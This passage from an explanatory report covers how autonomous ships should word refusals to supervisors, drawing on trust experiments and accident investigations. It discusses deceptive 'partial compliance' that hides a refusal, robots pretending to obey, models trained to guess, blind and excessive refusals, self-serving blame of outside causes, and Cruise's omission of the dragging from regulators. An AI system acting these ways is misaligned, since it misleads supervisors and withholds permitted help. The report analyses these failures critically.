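Repeated wording may be part of the explanation, along with frequency. The system had only two reasons to give, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice and may have tired of it, while people who saw two refusals read each once. A ship that reports a specific depth or vessel each time might do better, but Nahar and colleagues did not test varied reasons.

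Webb and colleagues describe a similar finding by Esterwood and Robert, who tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that failed several times. None of these restored trust to its original level. Webb and colleagues note that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover.

The low ratings did not spread to the rest of the system's answers. People who saw no refusals gave an average rating of 3.38 across all 18 replies, and people who saw two refusals with reasons gave 3.21. The two low ratings alone would account for the gap:

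(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 = 3.22.

The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the system as a whole either. However, people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than systems that refused. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones.

### People prefer a false answer to none

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, by about 0.8 points out of 5. They apparently valued having an answer at all. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train a model on users' preferences may therefore teach it to guess.

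Collision-avoidance software could develop the same fault if its maker tuned it to please supervisors. Supervisors might rate a program that always proposes a manoeuvre higher than one that sometimes reports that a hazard has no safe solution, even if some of the proposed manoeuvres were dangerous.

Refusals also did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate, although in principle they should if the system declines the questions it would get wrong. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right. If it withholds 15, of which 12 are wrong, then 77 of the remaining 85 are right, or 91 per cent. A supervisor with calibrated trust would rely more on those remaining proposals.

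But the participants may have been right not to give the system extra credit for refusing, because its refusals had not made it more accurate. Nahar and colleagues had rotated the refusals among the questions, and in every group exactly half of the remaining answers were false. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would notice well-chosen refusals.

An operator should ask the maker for figures on how accurate the system is when it answers and how often it refuses something it could have done correctly, rather than rely on anyone's impressions. Nahar and colleagues cite a test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of the language model Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but wrongly refused 57 per cent of the questions that had an answer. If a ship refused that often, wording its refusals better would not solve the problem.

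### The wording of a refusal

A refusal can omit the reason, give it, or go on to offer something else. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on requests a language model could not technically fulfil and one on requests its policy did not allow. People found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

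In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested similar styles of response on 480 people, who each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. For each request, participants imagined having either an innocent or a harmful motive, such as wanting classic jokes to fill a coffee-table book or to offend someone. The chatbot refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested another topic, complied in part or complied fully.

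People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason fell in between, and were rated slightly better than suggestions of another topic.

This result is less attractive given how Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance, as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never states that it is a refusal. Such a reply may be harmless in a chat about jokes, but on a ship it would mean that the supervisor orders a 30-degree turn, the ship turns 10 degrees, and the screen shows "Turning to starboard." The supervisor would think the order was being followed in full and might not find out otherwise until the other vessel was much closer.

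Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, warn against robots that appear to accept an order and then never carry it out. This gives people a false picture of what the robot does, and they may stop trusting or using it once they find out. When a ship carries out only part of an order, the operator can still benefit without being misled if the ship states what it has left out, as in "Turning 10 degrees of the 30 ordered: shallow water."

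Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the bluntness of a refusal should match the severity of the violation in the order. Briggs and colleagues also cite research in which a robot that asked for clarification of an improper order, rather than rejecting it, could have a bad moral influence on the person giving the order and on bystanders. Clear refusals also matter for a practical reason at sea, where a supervisor may mistake "Please confirm waypoint" for a routine check.

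### Refusing an unsafe order

A reasoned refusal can also raise trust when people can see that the order is dangerous. In *When Robots Say No* (not the firefighting study of the same name), Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) showed 54 people ten short written scenes. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated load. The robot either lifts the crate, declines, saying it is worried that someone could get hurt, or declines and offers to fetch a dolly. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

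The study shows that people trust a robot that declines a clearly unsafe order more than one that obeys. It does not show how much the robot's explanation added to that trust, because every refusal in the scenes came with a reason. An unexplained refusal might have scored nearly as well, since anyone reading about an overloaded crate can work out the reason. Supervisors often will not be able to, because the ship may have detected something they cannot see.

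Kuzmenko and Shvai did include plain refusals in a computer simulation, in which software agents practise when to decline. The simulated human's trust changes at each step by a fixed rule:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + safe-outcome bonus − accident penalty + explanation bonus,

where λ is the rate at which trust fades. The rule adds the explanation bonus whenever the agent explains a refusal, so explanations are bound to help. When the simulation shows that they do, it repeats its own assumption.

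The same work also gives a target for "balanced" trust of about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is the average of all the participants' trust ratings for the robots in the scenes. It does not measure how reliable any robot was, so an operator cannot use it to judge how much trust a system deserves.

### What people do when a robot objects

Briggs and Scheutz directly observed whether people would obey a robot's refusal or override it, which ratings do not show, in a series of experiments that Briggs and colleagues summarise. Participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of coloured drinks cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. The robot knocked over the other towers on command, but it protested when they chose the red one and showed signs of distress if they insisted. After three repeated requests, it obeyed.

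Nearly everyone who had other towers left turned to those first. Most of those who came back to the red tower ordered the robot to knock it down again, but between a third and a half of those who came back gave up before the robot ran out of protests. The researchers found the same effect when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot did not look human and when it protested in text.

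These results show that objections change what people do, but not that people are right to give way, since there was nothing wrong with knocking over the red tower. If a ship's software refused a turn because of a faulty depth sensor, a supervisor who gave way as easily would be acting on a false reading. The displays of distress may also have influenced people by making them feel sympathy, and there is no good reason to design a ship's software to do that.

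Briggs and Scheutz also proposed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order. Each unmet condition is a different reason to refuse, and the supervisor would respond differently to each. The examples in this table are invented.

| Condition | Why a ship might decline | What the supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has no chart for the area | Send the chart or steer manually |
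| Capacity | A thruster has failed | Choose a manoeuvre that doesn't need it |
| Priority and timing | It is already avoiding another vessel | Wait, or cancel the current manoeuvre |
| Role and obligation | The order came from a console without command | Transfer command first |
| Permissibility | The order would breach the COLREGs | Reconsider the order, or override it in an emergency |

"Unable" could mean any of these. Someone who guesses wrong may wait for a thruster that will never restart, or override a ship that could have carried out the command 20 seconds later. One word about the cause removes most of this uncertainty, as with the declined waypoint.

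A system can accurately report why it refused and still have refused for a bad reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of refusals by language models, cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. An autonomous ship might likewise refuse to cross the boundary of a work zone when crossing it is the only way to avoid a collision. If the ship reports that the boundary is the reason, its supervisor can at least see the mistake and override it.

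### Silence and late replies

Much less is known about systems that give no reply. The closest experiment compared a speaking robot with a mute one. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) showed 227 people videos of a humanoid robot. When someone presented an object, the robot turned its head either towards the object or in a random direction.

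In one experiment, with 110 people, the robot then played a recording of facts about the object. The recording didn't mention that the robot had looked the wrong way, but people did not trust the faulty robot significantly less than the working one (p = 0.179). In the other experiment, with 117 different people, the robot never spoke, and the fault reduced trust (p < 0.05). Krantz and colleagues conclude that speech can almost completely prevent this loss of trust.

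The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Krantz and colleagues randomly assigned people to a faulty or a working robot, but not to a speaking or a mute one. The people who heard the speaking robot were 27 years old on average, compared with 39 in the other experiment. They also believed they were comparing voices for a classroom robot, so they may have paid little attention to its head. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other also do not show that the two effects differ.

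The speaking robot that looked the wrong way scored 3.93 for perceived intelligence, while the mute robot that looked the right way scored 3.31. This should worry anyone who writes status messages, because if the result carries over to ships, a faulty system that sends many fluent messages could seem more capable than a working one that sends few.

Nobody had given the mute robot an order, so its silence was not a failure to reply. The firefighting robot was late to help but sent its message on time. Nobody in these experiments waited for an answer that never came, so the experiments cannot show how quickly a supervisor loses trust in a ship that does not reply, or whether a late reason is better than none.

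A supervisor can work out how to interpret silence, however, if the maker discloses how long replies usually take. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 gets no reply because something has failed, and that 99 per cent of normal replies arrive within 5 seconds. Of 1,000 orders, about 10 with slow replies and the 1 that failed would still be unanswered after 5 seconds, so the chance of a failure at that point is about 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. If all but 1 in 10,000 normal replies arrive within 20 seconds, the chance of a failure after 20 seconds of silence is about 91 per cent.

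With these figures, a supervisor who took over after 5 seconds would usually act too early, and one who waited a minute would usually waste time. A company could set the console to show a warning at 20 seconds. It needs the reply times to choose a sensible limit, and the maker can measure them without understanding anything about the neural network.

### Satisfaction, stated trust and reliance

Besides stated trust and reliance, these experiments measure satisfaction, or how much people like a reply. Only reliance directly affects the ship.

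Stated trust can be hard to separate from liking. Nahar and colleagues asked people 13 questions about the system, including whether it was likable, friendly, competent, trustworthy and useful. The answers were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into a single score. People who called the system trustworthy may have meant little more than that they enjoyed using it.

People may also rely on a system they don't trust because they have no alternative. Players in the firefighting game had to call the robot for half of the fires, whatever they thought of it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether players would have avoided the robot if they could. A supervisor whose ship has no manual mode would also have to rely on the system, so a high rate of use wouldn't show whether the supervisor trusted it.

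A few studies did record behaviour. Webb and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building in a simulated emergency. Nahar and colleagues describe an experiment with an AI-generated character that made up answers to 52 per cent of unanswerable questions. People accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases. Nahar and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on a language model when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...".

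Lower reliance is good only if the system's answers are unreliable. As with proposals, a company would need to know how often supervisors accept correct refusals and how often they override incorrect ones. None of the refusal experiments described here reports both figures.

### Reasons that restore trust and reasons that soothe

Whether a reason ought to restore trust depends on what it reveals about the refusal. Suppose that a ship declines 100 orders over a year, 90 because of a real hazard and 10 because of a software or sensor fault. A supervisor who sees only "Unable" should think that the refusal is 90 per cent likely to be right. A reason should change that estimate according to Bayes' rule:

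odds after the reason = odds before it × P(reason | hazard) / P(reason | fault).

If the software attaches an equally convincing reason to every refusal, the two probabilities are the same, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Any increase in the supervisor's trust is then unjustified.

A reason that the supervisor can check helps them tell real hazards from faults. For example, if the ship gives shallow water as its reason, the chart might confirm this for 85 of the 90 real hazards but only 2 of the 10 faults.

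| What the supervisor knows | Refusals that fit | Chance that the refusal is right |
|---|---|---|
| The ship declined | 100 | 90% |
| The ship declined and gave a reason that nobody checked | 100 | 90% |
| The chart confirms the reason | 87 | 98% |
| The chart contradicts the reason | 13 | 38% |

Checking a reason can lower a supervisor's trust as well as raise it, which is the main practical difference between a reason that informs the supervisor and one that only reassures them.

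By this standard, players in the firefighting game were right to trust the robot again, but partly by luck. The robot really was helping someone, so it deserved nearly all the trust they gave back, and the players who read "I'm busy" trusted it too little. However, players could not see the person it was helping, so if the robot had sent the same message while stuck behind a door, they would have seen the same screen and presumably given the same ratings.

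The reasons given for refusals in the question-answering study had even less to do with the facts. Nahar and colleagues chose which reason to attach to each question, and they caution that the reasons are not reports of the model's internal state. The reasons still raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, and it made no difference which of the two reasons people read. Krantz's robot seems to have kept people's trust with speech that did not explain the fault.

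These experiments suggest that a false reason would work about as well as a true one as long as nobody can check it, but they don't prove it, because none of them compared true reasons with false ones. They also ended before anyone discovered that a reason was false. Discovery could leave trust lower than if the system had given no reason, as Briggs and colleagues expect for robots that only pretend to accept an order.

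Some reasons also repair trust better than others. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A maker that tests its messages on users may therefore end up with software that cites outside causes, such as weather, too often. An operator can check for this by picking 50 refusals at random each year, tracing each one in the logs, and comparing the real causes with the reported ones. If the ship's messages attributed 45 of the refusals to traffic or weather and the logs confirm only 30, the messages gave the wrong cause for the other 15.

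Kox and colleagues, also cited by Webb and colleagues, found that more transparent explanations after a robot's mistake led to higher and steadier trust. That is useful if the robot remains reliable, but steady trust is dangerous if the robot is getting worse. An operator would want supervisors to trust a ship less as its performance declines.

### From games and chats to trained crews

The people in these experiments differ a good deal from a crew at sea. Zheng, Nahar and Krantz recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with volunteers, and Webb recruited 24 of the 38 players there. Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants had an average age of 22. Most participants had known the system for only a few minutes and would suffer no harm if they misjudged it.

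The firefighting game is the closest match to remote supervision. The player and the robot were in different places, each had information the other lacked, and the player needed help urgently. A trained supervisor's trust would probably drop by a different amount. Someone who has worked with a ship for six months can weigh one refusal against a long record, while a player had only ten minutes with the robot. But experienced officers may be less forgiving when software refuses a direct order from someone responsible for the ship.

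The chat studies are less like remote operations, because their participants could not ask why, rephrase the request or turn to a colleague. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines refusals in mental-health support, treats a refusal as an experience that develops over a whole interaction. This suits a remote operations centre better, since supervisors can repeat an order, call the maker and read the log the next morning. They will also tell the next shift what happened, so one unexplained refusal may affect the trust of people who never saw it.

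In Nahar's experiment the system refused 11 per cent of the questions in one group and 22 per cent in the other. Refusals at sea should be much rarer than in either group, because an operator would be unlikely to keep a ship that declined one order in five. Crews may therefore welcome a reason more, but they will also have less practice in dealing with refusals.

Training could compensate for some of this. Zheng and colleagues found that people's reactions depended mostly on whether the reply matched what they expected, and hardly at all on the motive behind the request. If that holds for officers, giving them, before departure, a list of the orders a ship will decline might prevent much of the initial loss of trust that the firefighting robot's reason could not prevent. None of these studies tested such a list, but it would be easy to try.

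People reacted badly to short, unexplained refusals in both the chat studies and the firefighting game, so this finding is the most likely to carry over to ships. The size of the effect is much less certain. Pleasantness, such as whether the software apologises, probably matters less to a ship's officer with a ferry approaching.

Silence may affect crews more than it affects the public. On a ship's bridge, the helmsman repeats each steering order aloud before carrying it out, so officers learn to treat a missing reply as a sign that something is wrong. That habit can stay useful at a remote console if the ship acknowledges every order on arrival and reports separately whether it will carry the order out.

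## What operators were not told: accident investigations and fleet records

Unlike the experiments on refusals, accidents put people in danger. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct, to a fraction of a second, what a system did and what the people in charge of it could see. Much of the best evidence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates causes without assigning blame. US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate.

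Accidents are a biased sample. Investigators rarely study voyages on which the same message was missing and nothing went wrong, so they usually have no comparison group and cannot estimate how much a missing message raises the risk. Hindsight also makes warnings look more obvious than they were. Someone who knows that a ship ran aground can pick out the small warning that mattered, but the officer on watch saw it among many other displays, most of which showed nothing wrong. Accident reports are therefore better evidence of how information got lost than of how often that leads to harm.

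### A ship that lost its position signal

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, though Lee and See's summary of the accident gives 24 hours.

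About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not correct for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track by about half a nautical mile every hour. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

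The receiver did signal the change, in four ways.

| Signal from the receiver | Why it did not reach the officers |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second in total | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high | Officers read the coordinates on the same screen but missed the letters |
| A code in the data that marked the position as invalid | The autopilot's software did not check the code |
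| A switch that could set off an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm to it |

The main console looked the same as before. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier voyages. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart agreed with the console.

The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position the autopilot calculated. But the autopilot's calculation was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions shared the same error and agreed. The ship also had a separate receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system. The autopilot received both the Loran-C and GPS positions but could not compare them. Near Bermuda, officers expected the two to agree to within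 a mile. At half a mile of drift an hour, an alarm comparing them would have sounded within about four hours, even if set to a difference of one mile. That was more than a day before the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been cross-checking deliberately.

Part of the problem was a mismatch between Raytheon's GPS receiver and STN Atlas's autopilot. STN Atlas expected a receiver without a satellite position to send blank fields, but Raytheon's sent estimates marked as invalid. STN Atlas told investigators that it had known about the Loran-C backup during the ship's construction, but that nobody had told it the GPS receiver would switch to dead reckoning. A company that buys parts from several makers should therefore ask each of them what its part sends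 when it fails and how the part receiving that output will handle it. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through these questions for every component, would probably have exposed the weakness.

Connecting the external alarm might have prevented the accident. The NTSB concluded that the officers would have learned of the antenna problem shortly after leaving Bermuda if someone had connected that alarm, or if the receiver had kept sounding until someone silenced it. The crew's conduct on previous voyages supports this. When the GPS signal had become unreliable, the autopilot's loud alarm had usually sounded, and the officers had switched the autopilot to another mode.

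Even so, the officers missed or ignored several other warnings. The chief officer saw a target on the radar and assumed it was the buoy he was expecting. The second officer told the master he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. Lookouts reported red lights that were not normally visible from the correct lane, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did nothing. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by poor training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's inaction.

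After the accident, STN Atlas updated how its systems read receiver data and took steps to prevent their use with receivers that can switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB asked manufacturers for alarms that continue until someone silences them, and for navigation systems that compare data from several independent receivers.

### A car that waited before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's own data.

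| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
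| 1.2 | Predicted a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

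Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash when the second was up, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

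An alert at the start of the delay would have come too late to do much good. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had to brake about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, and the delay began 1.2 seconds before it. The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted warning and emergency braking system that could have warned the driver earlier, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. The automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but a separate British track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or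 slowed a good deal before hitting it.

The driver was watching a television programme that streamed on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and the company's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A driver who is looking away needs an audible warning, since she will miss one shown on the car's display.

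Uber was both maker and operator, so the accident can't be explained by trade secrecy or by a supplier withholding information. Uber also failed to use information it already had. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after a report of a possible violation, they often found one. In less than a year they identified 18 drivers who had used their phones. A few months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

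Most of the changes Uber made after the crash increased the car's ability to act. Uber removed the delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash, kept the record of an object's movement when the software reclassified it, and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. By the time of the NTSB's report, it had limited its tests to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

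### A function that pilots did not know about

In the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the missing information was much more basic. The aircraft had a function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), that pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from one of these sensors triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS responded to another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

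MCAS could act on a single faulty sensor and activate repeatedly, and The Independent reports that pilots could not overcome its force when the aircraft was flying fast. Yet the head of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) said, in a statement quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training contained any information about MCAS. The committee concluded in its final report that the missing information made it difficult for the Lion Air crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure.

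If the manual had described MCAS, pilots could have learned to recognise it and practised stopping it before it activated in flight. That would probably have helped, but knowing about MCAS was not enough to prevent the second accident. Boeing had told airlines about it after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew still lost control.

Another missing disclosure could have helped before the Lion Air aircraft's last flight. The aircraft had two of these sensors, and an indicator was supposed to show when they disagreed. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), KNKT found that this indicator had not been developed correctly, so flight crews could not record the error and maintenance staff did not know to look for a badly calibrated sensor. A technician on the ground could have checked the sensor without the time pressure that pilots face. For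 many faults in autonomous ships, too, the most valuable message may be one that an engineer reads in port.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to act only when both sensors agree and to activate only once in response to a false reading. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that KNKT recommended activating the alert that warns when the sensors disagree. An airline gets little benefit from a manufacturer's warning if it files it in an outdated manual, and KNKT also told Lion Air to update its manuals promptly and manage its hazard reports better.

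The investigators found that missing information was one of several causes of the Lion Air accident. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes one of them as saying that the crash would not have happened if any one of nine factors had been absent. If that is right, a page in the manual might have prevented the accident, but so might a better sensor test or better communication between the pilots. The accident alone can't show which of these changes would prevent the most accidents in future.

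### When alerts hide the important one

The same crews also received too many alerts. In both accidents, the false reading set off several warnings at once, including a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) as finding that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload, and that this combination did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. (The magazine also lists a flashing light for disagreement between the sensors, which is hard to reconcile with KNKT's finding about the Lion Air aircraft.)

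Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. The NTSB pointed out that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, permitted such assumptions without clear instructions to consider other alerts that might be sounding in the cockpit. It recommended that safety assessments consider how all possible alerts affect pilots' responses. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that the agency did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB's work therefore shows that the assumption was unsafe, but not how much the extra alerts contributed to either crash.

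For ships, this means a maker should test an alert together with the others that the same fault would cause. A false position might set off warnings about the track, the chart, the traffic and the autopilot within a few seconds. The display could group them under one line, "GPS and radar positions disagree", if the software can identify the common cause. If it can't, the display should at least show which alert came first.

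Frequent alerts can also do harm by leading people to switch them off. Officers on the *Royal Majesty* normally set its depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In harbour it would have sounded constantly, so they set it to zero, and nobody reset it before this voyage. At the usual setting, according to the NTSB, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. A silent line on the console reading "Depth alarm: 0 m" would have disclosed that the officers had no such protection.

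Uber held back its alert for much the same reason, and its worry about false alarms was reasonable even though its solution was dangerous. Suppose a car sounded a warning for every object it could not classify, 100 times an hour, and only 1 warning in 50,000 required the driver to brake. A driver on four-hour shifts would hear 400 warnings per shift and a real one about once in 125 shifts, by which time few people would still be looking up. If the car warned only about unclassified objects moving towards its lane, and this cut the number to two an hour without missing any real hazards, 1 warning in 1,000 would require braking. That is still a poor ratio, but the driver would hear only eight warnings per shift. Operators can ask makers for the number of alerts per hour and the share that required action, then check both figures against their own logs.

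### An operator that left out the worst part

Operators can also withhold information, as General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, did in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

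Cruise employees had learned about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting regulators. They played a video of the crash, or tried to, but did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles later disagreed about how much of the video officials had seen. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had relied on the video to convey what happened, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

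Cruise could have told regulators in one sentence that after the impact, the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Regulators could then have asked at once whether every other Cruise car would do the same. A video may contain this information, but viewers can easily miss it if no one points it out, just as an insurer can easily miss an important fact when sent every log file.

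California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later agreed to pay the federal regulator a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The omission probably hurt Cruise far more than an honest account of the software error would have.

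The crash also matters for the design of fallback states, the low-risk conditions that a system enters when something goes wrong. Pulling over is usually sensible, but here it made the injuries worse. Stopping a ship's engines might be safe in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel with a strong current. The ship's operator needs to know beforehand what it will do after a collision, and whether the software first checks that moving or stopping is safe.

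### Many vehicles asking for help at once

A fleet can fail in a way that no single vehicle does. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in traffic and added to the congestion.

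If ten people each take 20 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 30 a minute. If 300 cars ask within the same minute, as they might during a power cut, the last one waits about ten minutes. On an ordinary day, with five requests a minute, hardly any car waits, so the company could learn almost nothing about a power cut from its average response time in normal operation.

Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could decide more quickly without asking. No one had disclosed beforehand an estimate of how many requests a single outside event could trigger. Remote operations centres need the same estimate, because a plan for one person to supervise six ships depends on the ships needing help at different times. Jammed satellite signals or sudden fog could affect all six at once.

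Drivers behind a stopped robotaxi also needed information, because they could not tell whether it had broken down or would move in ten seconds. A sign reading "Waiting for remote confirmation" would have explained the stop, and an expected waiting time would have helped them decide whether to go around.

No timeline like the one from Tempe has been published for the 2025 collision of two US Navy boats off California, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second boat failed to detect the stopped one or detected it and continued anyway. A maker would need to disclose detection results for stationary boats in the first case and the rules its planner applies to them in the second.

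### Learning from uneventful trips

Fleet records can supply some of what accident investigations lack, but only if they include more than collisions. Before the death in Tempe, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, none of which pointed to a problem with people crossing the road. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, pedestrians vandalized the car in two, and the test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in another.

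Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that experience did not rule out a fatal crash. Even if none of those trips had ended in a death, the true rate could still have been as high as 6 deaths per 100,000 trips, by the rule of thumb for runs without a failure. Of the 37 incidents, 25 were rear-end crashes, which might mean that the test cars braked unexpectedly or simply that cars often get hit from behind. Telling which requires the number of miles driven and the rate of rear-end crashes for ordinary cars on the same roads.

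A record of near misses would have been more useful. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the cars logged how the software classified what it detected. Before anyone was hurt, the company could have searched the logs for people whose classification changed as they crossed and counted how often the software lost track of them.

Shipping companies could use the same method to estimate what a particular disclosure is worth. In an invented example, a company searches a year of logs and finds 200 occasions on which a ship lost its satellite position. On some ships an alarm sounds at the main console, while on others only the receiver's screen changes.

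| | Alarm at the console | Receiver's screen only |
|---|---|---|
| Times the signal was lost | 120 | 80 |
| Noticed within ten minutes | 114 (95%) | 32 (40%) |
| Ship more than a mile off its track | 1 | 6 |

No ship ran aground in any of the 200 cases, so no accident investigator would have looked at them, but together they provide more evidence about the alarm than a single grounding could. Ships with console alarms may also be newer and have better-trained crews, so the company would have to check whether the gap remains among ships of the same age. If it does, the company has good grounds to insist on the alarm in its next contract.

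## Disclosure rules for autonomous ships

A shipping company can ask for a particular alarm in a contract, but a maker will find it harder to refuse if a published rule already calls for it. The main international text for autonomous ships is the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted it in May 2026 and published it as an annex to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

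### A voluntary code, for now

The committee invited governments to apply the Code from 1 July 2026, but the Code is voluntary and its provisions are worded as what "should" happen. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, if they have autonomous or remotely operated functions that existing rules do not adequately address. It excludes warships, so it would not have applied to the Navy boats that collided off California. The committee also asked governments to apply it where practicable to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which probably include most of the small uncrewed survey boats now in use.

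A voluntary code can become binding on a particular ship if its flag state, the country where it is registered, requires compliance for approval, or if a buyer or insurer requires compliance by contract.

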